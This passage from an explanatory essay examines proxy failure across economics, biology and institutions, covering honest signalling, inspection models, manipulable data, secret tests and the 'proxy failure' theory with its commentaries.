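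Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same website. After the site gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters, the correlation between a letter's fit and callbacks from employers immediately fell by 52 per cent, and the fall was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on work histories, which an AI tool can't produce in a few seconds. Work histories may be a poor replacement, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could observe, including a worker's reputation on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

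### Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea in 1975 to explain the peacock's tail. A large tail makes survival harder, so a male who survives with one must be in good condition. Zahavi called such traits handicaps and came to believe that they are reliable signals because they are wasteful. Many biologists doubted this until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which low-quality males lose more fitness than high-quality ones for the same increase in the signal. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Grafen claimed to have shown that a trait that signals quality has to be a handicap.

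Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that his model supports a different idea. Each male in the model invests the amount in his signal that benefits him most, given his condition, and selection favours efficiency over waste. They conclude that the costs honest signallers actually bear are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

A measure's reliability depends on what it would cost to cheat, as the employer's example shows. If each point cost both kinds of worker 2, applications would be costly and would not separate the able workers from the others. If each point cost able workers nothing and the others 3, a standard of 3 would separate them, and nobody would bear any cost. Differences in benefit can also make a signal reliable. If calling for food exposes every chick to a risk worth 3, and a meal is worth 5 to a hungry chick and 1 to a full one, only the hungry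 ones will call.

In animals too, a signal can lose its tie to fitness when there is an easier way to produce it. In many birds and fish, females prefer redder males, and biologists often regard the carotenoid pigments behind the colour as a reliable sign of fitness. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, point out that some male fish make other red pigments, which may take less effort, and that some male birds have feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment. Females can't always distinguish these colours from those produced by carotenoids.

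### Signals that bodies limit

Some signals depend on physical limits rather than on what an animal gives up to produce them. The biologist John Maynard Smith called these index signals. For example, a small animal usually can't call as deeply as a large one of the same species, however hard it tries.

The vocal tract acts roughly like a tube closed at one end. The resonances of such a tube are c/(2L) apart, where c is the speed of sound and L is the tube's length. If c is 350 metres per second, the resonances are 350 hertz apart in a 50-centimetre tract and 250 hertz apart in a 70-centimetre tract, so the longer tract sounds deeper.

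Even this leaves some room for exaggeration. Red deer stags pull the larynx down towards the breastbone when they roar, which lengthens the vocal tract. A stag that could stretch his tract from 50 to 70 centimetres would sound like a much larger stag whose larynx was at rest. But the larynx can go no lower than the breastbone, and larger stags have longer necks. If every stag stretches as far as he can, listeners can still rank them by size once they allow for the stretching. They lose information only to the extent that stags of the same size differ in how far they can stretch.

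An animal may also be able to improve a performance it can't fake. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns have to race for them. John and colleagues cite a case in which 18 newborn Virginia opossums reached the pouch and competed for 13 teats. They interpret the race as a test of quality, in which a weaker newborn with strong forearms can beat a healthier one that grew evenly. A newborn can't fake its arrival, but it can be faster because its forearms developed more and the rest of its body less, much as test scores can rise when schools neglect untested subjects.

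### The risk of an inspection

Where counterfeits are possible and cheap, inspection may still deter them. Say that a score brings a reward of 10. Honest work costs 6 and a counterfeit costs 2, but an inspector catches a counterfeiter with probability d, and the penalty is then 10. Honesty pays 10 − 6 = 4. Counterfeiting pays 10 − 2 − 10d = 8 − 10d on average. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if

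4 > 8 − 10d, which means d > 0.4.

In general, d must exceed the difference between the two costs divided by the penalty. The reward cancels out because both methods earn it.

The reward doesn't cancel out for people who can't do the honest work, because they compare counterfeiting with getting nothing. They will counterfeit as long as 8 − 10d is above zero, where d is the detection rate, so deterring them takes a detection rate above 0.8. If the reward doubled and the penalty stayed the same, even certain detection wouldn't deter them, because they would still gain 18 − 10 = 8.

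| Cost of a counterfeit | Break-even d for people who can do the work | Break-even d for people who can't |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

An inspector who catches half of all counterfeiters deters counterfeiting when a counterfeit costs 2 to make, because honesty pays 4 and cheating pays 3. If a new tool cuts that cost to 0.5, cheating pays 4.5, even though the inspector still catches half. The tool may also make counterfeits harder to spot, which would lower the share caught just when it needs to rise.

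Heavier penalties help, and a penalty of 20 halves the figures in the middle column, but they also fall on workers the inspector wrongly condemns. With a penalty of 10, if he condemns an honest worker with probability f, that worker earns 4 − 10f on average, and the condition becomes d − f > 0.4. An inspector who catches nine in ten counterfeiters but also condemns half the honest workers therefore deters cheating no better than one who catches four in ten and condemns no honest workers.

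Some manipulation may fail. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who have three choices. They can improve, which is harder but certain to get them accepted, manipulate their features, which is easier but uncertain to work, or do nothing. The best choice depends partly on where a person starts relative to the threshold for acceptance.

### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

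In the audit example, any given action was equally hard for everyone who could do the work. In practice, some people are much better at gaming than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) therefore gives each person two hidden characteristics: her natural action, which is what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and her gaming ability, which is how easily she can raise her action above it. The more that depends on the action she takes, the more it reveals about her gaming ability and the less it reveals about her natural action.

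A simple version, from Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, suits a search engine that wants to rank websites by relevance. Let

x = η + mβγ,

where x is what the engine observes about a site, η is the site's true relevance and γ is the owner's skill at pleasing search engines. β is the weight the engine gives to x, and m is larger if the data is easier to manipulate or more is at stake. Count η and γ from their averages, and suppose they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The correlation between x and η is then

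1/√(1 + m²β²).

With β = 1, the correlation is 0.71 if m is 1, and only 0.32 if m is 3.

If every owner were equally skilled, all of them would add the same amount to x, and the engine could subtract it. Spence's workers also reveal their type perfectly, because they differ in only one respect. But when owners differ in skill, a high x may come from a relevant site or from a mediocre one with an expert owner, and the engine can't distinguish the two.

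How much weight should the engine give to x? It scores each site as βx and wants the result to be close to η. With m = 1, the error is

β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η,

so the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

| Weight β | Correlation of x with relevance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

Before the engine uses x, no owner manipulates it, so x equals η and a weight of 1 looks perfect. Once owners respond to that weight, the error is as large as if the engine ignored x. If an engineer then re-estimates the weight from the new data, she gets 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight in use, so a weight of 1 leads to an estimate of 0.5. Owners gain less from manipulating x at this lower weight, so they do it less, and her next estimates are 0.8 and then 0.61. The estimates eventually settle at 0.68, which is the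 best weight for the data that owners produce in response to it.

A weight of 0.59 is better than 0.68. Because 0.68 is already the best weight for the data at that point, lowering it slightly would do almost no harm if the data stayed the same. But a lower weight also discourages manipulation, which improves the data. The engineer has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though the data will then look good enough to justify 0.74, because owners will start to manipulate more if she raises it.

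A dominant search engine can commit in this way, but a single bank or college among many can't. Applicants will prepare for the test whatever one college does, so each college does best to use the scores fully, and admissions become less accurate at all of them. Frankel and Kartik also show that letting more people see a result can make it less informative for those who already used it. For example, if employers begin to consult a school test, pupils have another reason to cram.

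The advice assumes that gaming has no value in itself. But a college may value the ability to prepare for exams, because its courses have exams too. In the example with m = 1, if that ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college cares about, the college should give the scores more weight than at the settling point, rather than less. The advice can also reverse if the studying itself is worthwhile. The model uses only straight-line rules, and Frankel and Kartik present it as a qualitative point, so 0.59 is not a recommendation.

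### Several measures at once

When a score uses several kinds of data, Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the kind that is easiest to manipulate. For a credit score, that might mean relying more on how long someone has had credit and less on how much of it they are using this month.

Adding measures shrinks the kernel to the differences that all of them miss, but most of the original kernel may remain. With five independent linear measures of 100 attributes, there are still 95 independent directions in which the attributes can change without changing any of the five scores.

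But using several measures can make faking less worthwhile, even when each is easy to fake. In the audit example, if honest work raises three scores together at a cost of 6, and each score costs 2 to fake separately, faking all three also costs 6. The break-even detection rate falls from 0.4 to zero. Studying was worthwhile for the pupil with an exam mark and a homework mark for the same reason. The advantage disappears if one trick fakes every score, as when a clerk can alter the whole file. It also shrinks as people get better at faking. If practice reduces the cost of each fake to 1, the total is 3 and the break-even rate rises to 0.3.

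In the University of Bonn interview, Braganza says that combining proxies is almost always useful, but that each addition takes time and money. His father, who worked in a hospital, saw the number of administrators grow relative to the medical staff. Braganza draws on the historian Jerry Muller, who argues that at some point an organisation has to stop adding indicators and rely more on people's own desire to do the job well.

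### Secret and rotating tests

A secret test may leave out as much as a public one, but the people who take it don't know what it leaves out. Suppose a course has 100 topics and the exam asks one question on each of ten. If pupils know which ten, they can learn only those and get full marks. If the examiner picks the ten at random and keeps them secret, a pupil who has learned only ten topics will get one question right on average. The average mark now depends on all 100 topics, although each exam still covers only ten.

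Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks who knows better than his employer which one is easier for him. If the employer keeps him uncertain about how much each task counts towards his pay, he divides his effort more evenly than he would under a transparent contract. In the published version, they mention that Google became more secretive about its search algorithm to prevent manipulation, although many retailers wanted it to be more open.

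Keeping the choice of exam topics secret makes results noisier and harder to challenge. A pupil who knows half the topics expects five marks out of ten but can easily get three or seven by luck. Secrecy also leaves honest people with less guidance about what matters. A random draw can't include anything missing from the list of topics, so the exam doesn't measure a pupil's curiosity however well the examiner keeps the secret.

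Each use of a secret test also reveals part of it. If every exam draws ten questions at random from a fixed bank of 100, and pupils pass them on, they will have seen about 65 per cent of the bank after ten exams. Benchmark contamination is the same problem in language models. Retiring questions after one use prevents this, but someone has to write new ones, and pupils can still learn the examiner's habits. Changing which subject counts each year works only if nobody can predict the order. Otherwise, people will put their effort into whichever subject counts that year.

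### Looking at a sample directly

An inspector can instead ignore the score and examine some of the work itself. This removes whatever she can see from the kernel for the pieces she examines, but affects the rest only by deterrence. The detection rate d is the share of work she inspects multiplied by her chance of recognising a counterfeit. If she recognises 80 per cent of the counterfeits she inspects, she has to inspect half of all the work to reach the 0.4 in the original example. If each inspection costs 3, that averages 1.5 per piece of work, or 15 per cent of the reward.

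If counterfeits come to take no effort to make, the required rate rises to 0.6 and she has to inspect three-quarters of the work. If they also become so good that she recognises only half of them, even inspecting everything gives a rate of only 0.5, which is too low. She then needs a heavier penalty or a better way to inspect, such as more time or access to records of how someone did the work. An inspector's approval can readily become another proxy, as it did with Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had only a few minutes for each answer.

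Inspectors can save money by concentrating on the people most likely to cheat. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) looks for these people by assuming that everyone faces the same rewards and the same basic costs of manipulation, but that some are more averse to it than others. Its examples include health insurance plans that report patients as sicker than they are. But people who learn what attracts an inspector's attention will try to avoid it, so some checks should stay random.

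### One theory for brains, firms and evolution

John and colleagues propose a theory of what they call proxy failure, a process common to peacocks, embryos and office workers. They describe it with four terms: regulator, goal, agent and proxy. A regulator is anything that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. It may be a government, a market or a population of peahens, and nobody involved has to intend anything.

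John and colleagues argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises under two conditions. The regulator's response to the proxy must affect the agents, and the system must be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. Agents, or blind selection among them, will then tend to find the easiest way to raise the proxy. John and colleagues expect more complex systems to offer more ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal equally well, though they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

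John and colleagues treat dopamine as the brain's proxy for how valuable an action is. Addictive drugs raise dopamine signals directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug and neglects other things. The "agents" in this case are patterns of neural activity that compete for attention and energy. The biology of addiction was already well established, and John and colleagues add the comparison with other cases of proxy failure.

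A company that paid typists by the keystroke apparently found that they were tapping the same key over lunch. A bank that rewarded branch managers for customer satisfaction ended up rewarding some of its least profitable branches.

In pregnancy, the mother's body originally used luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce an imitation. Mothers' bodies came to require more of it, and embryos responded by producing more, so that they now make enormous amounts. John and colleagues call such an arms race the proxy treadmill, and they see the same pattern when universities demand extracurricular activities because everyone has high grades. A participant that drops out alone can lose ground to the others. When Princeton University tried to limit high grades, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the attempt.

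On this account, selection among the regulators themselves limits proxy failure. Markets eliminate some firms that rely on bad measures, and a bird that is easily fooled leaves fewer healthy offspring. This pressure can pass down through an organisation, because managers who fear bankruptcy have a reason to check their departments' figures, and department heads have a reason to check their staff's. Regulators under little pressure, such as some public institutions, can keep using a bad measure for a long time.

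This limit protects only the goal at the top. Competition penalizes a food company for losing money, but not necessarily for making its customers ill. Whether a proxy has failed also depends on whose goal one has in mind. Sweetness receptors evolved to detect sugar, but aspartame triggers them with hardly any calories. The receptors fail as sugar detectors in this case, but people on a diet buy aspartame for that reason.

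### Objections to the theory

The journal published the article with commentaries, some of which accepted the theory. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024) finds the case for a single phenomenon convincing and applies it to measures of animal welfare. Other commentaries objected to the examples or the scope.

One commentary denies that runaway sexual selection and the marsupials' race are failures. In runaway selection, females prefer a trait partly because their sons will inherit it and attract mates. There is a good case for this objection. If her sons' long tails bring a peahen more grandchildren, her preference helps her reproduce even if the tails don't indicate health. And a newborn marsupial that can't reach a teat will die, so it needs speed to survive, even though speed is also a sign of something else. The same commentary proposes warning colours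 as a better example and stresses that costs determine whether such signals fail, which fits the models of Spence and Grafen.

A second objection concerns rules of thumb, which also substitute something easy to observe for what a person wants to know. The commentator argues that these don't fail through feedback, perhaps because the regulator and the agents want the same thing. If so, agents undermine a proxy only when their interests conflict with the regulator's. That seems right for deliberate gaming, but Nguyen's holidaymakers with step counters had no opponent and still lost sight of why they were walking.

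Another commentator rejects the opening example, arguing that counting dead rats in Hanoi was part of an exploitative colonial project rather than a faulty proxy. The commentator sees a deeper mistake in believing that any single standard can stand for an idea such as hygiene. This is a useful warning against treating a political conflict as a design error, but it leaves open the narrower question of why people could earn the bounty without reducing the number of rats.

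The commentary on universities argues that John and colleagues understate the problem. It describes participants who worsen each other's proxy failures, and outsiders who profit from them. For example, a publisher might charge for easy publication, while the author gets a longer list of papers and the university gets a better ranking. Each does well by its own measure, so none has much reason to correct the others.
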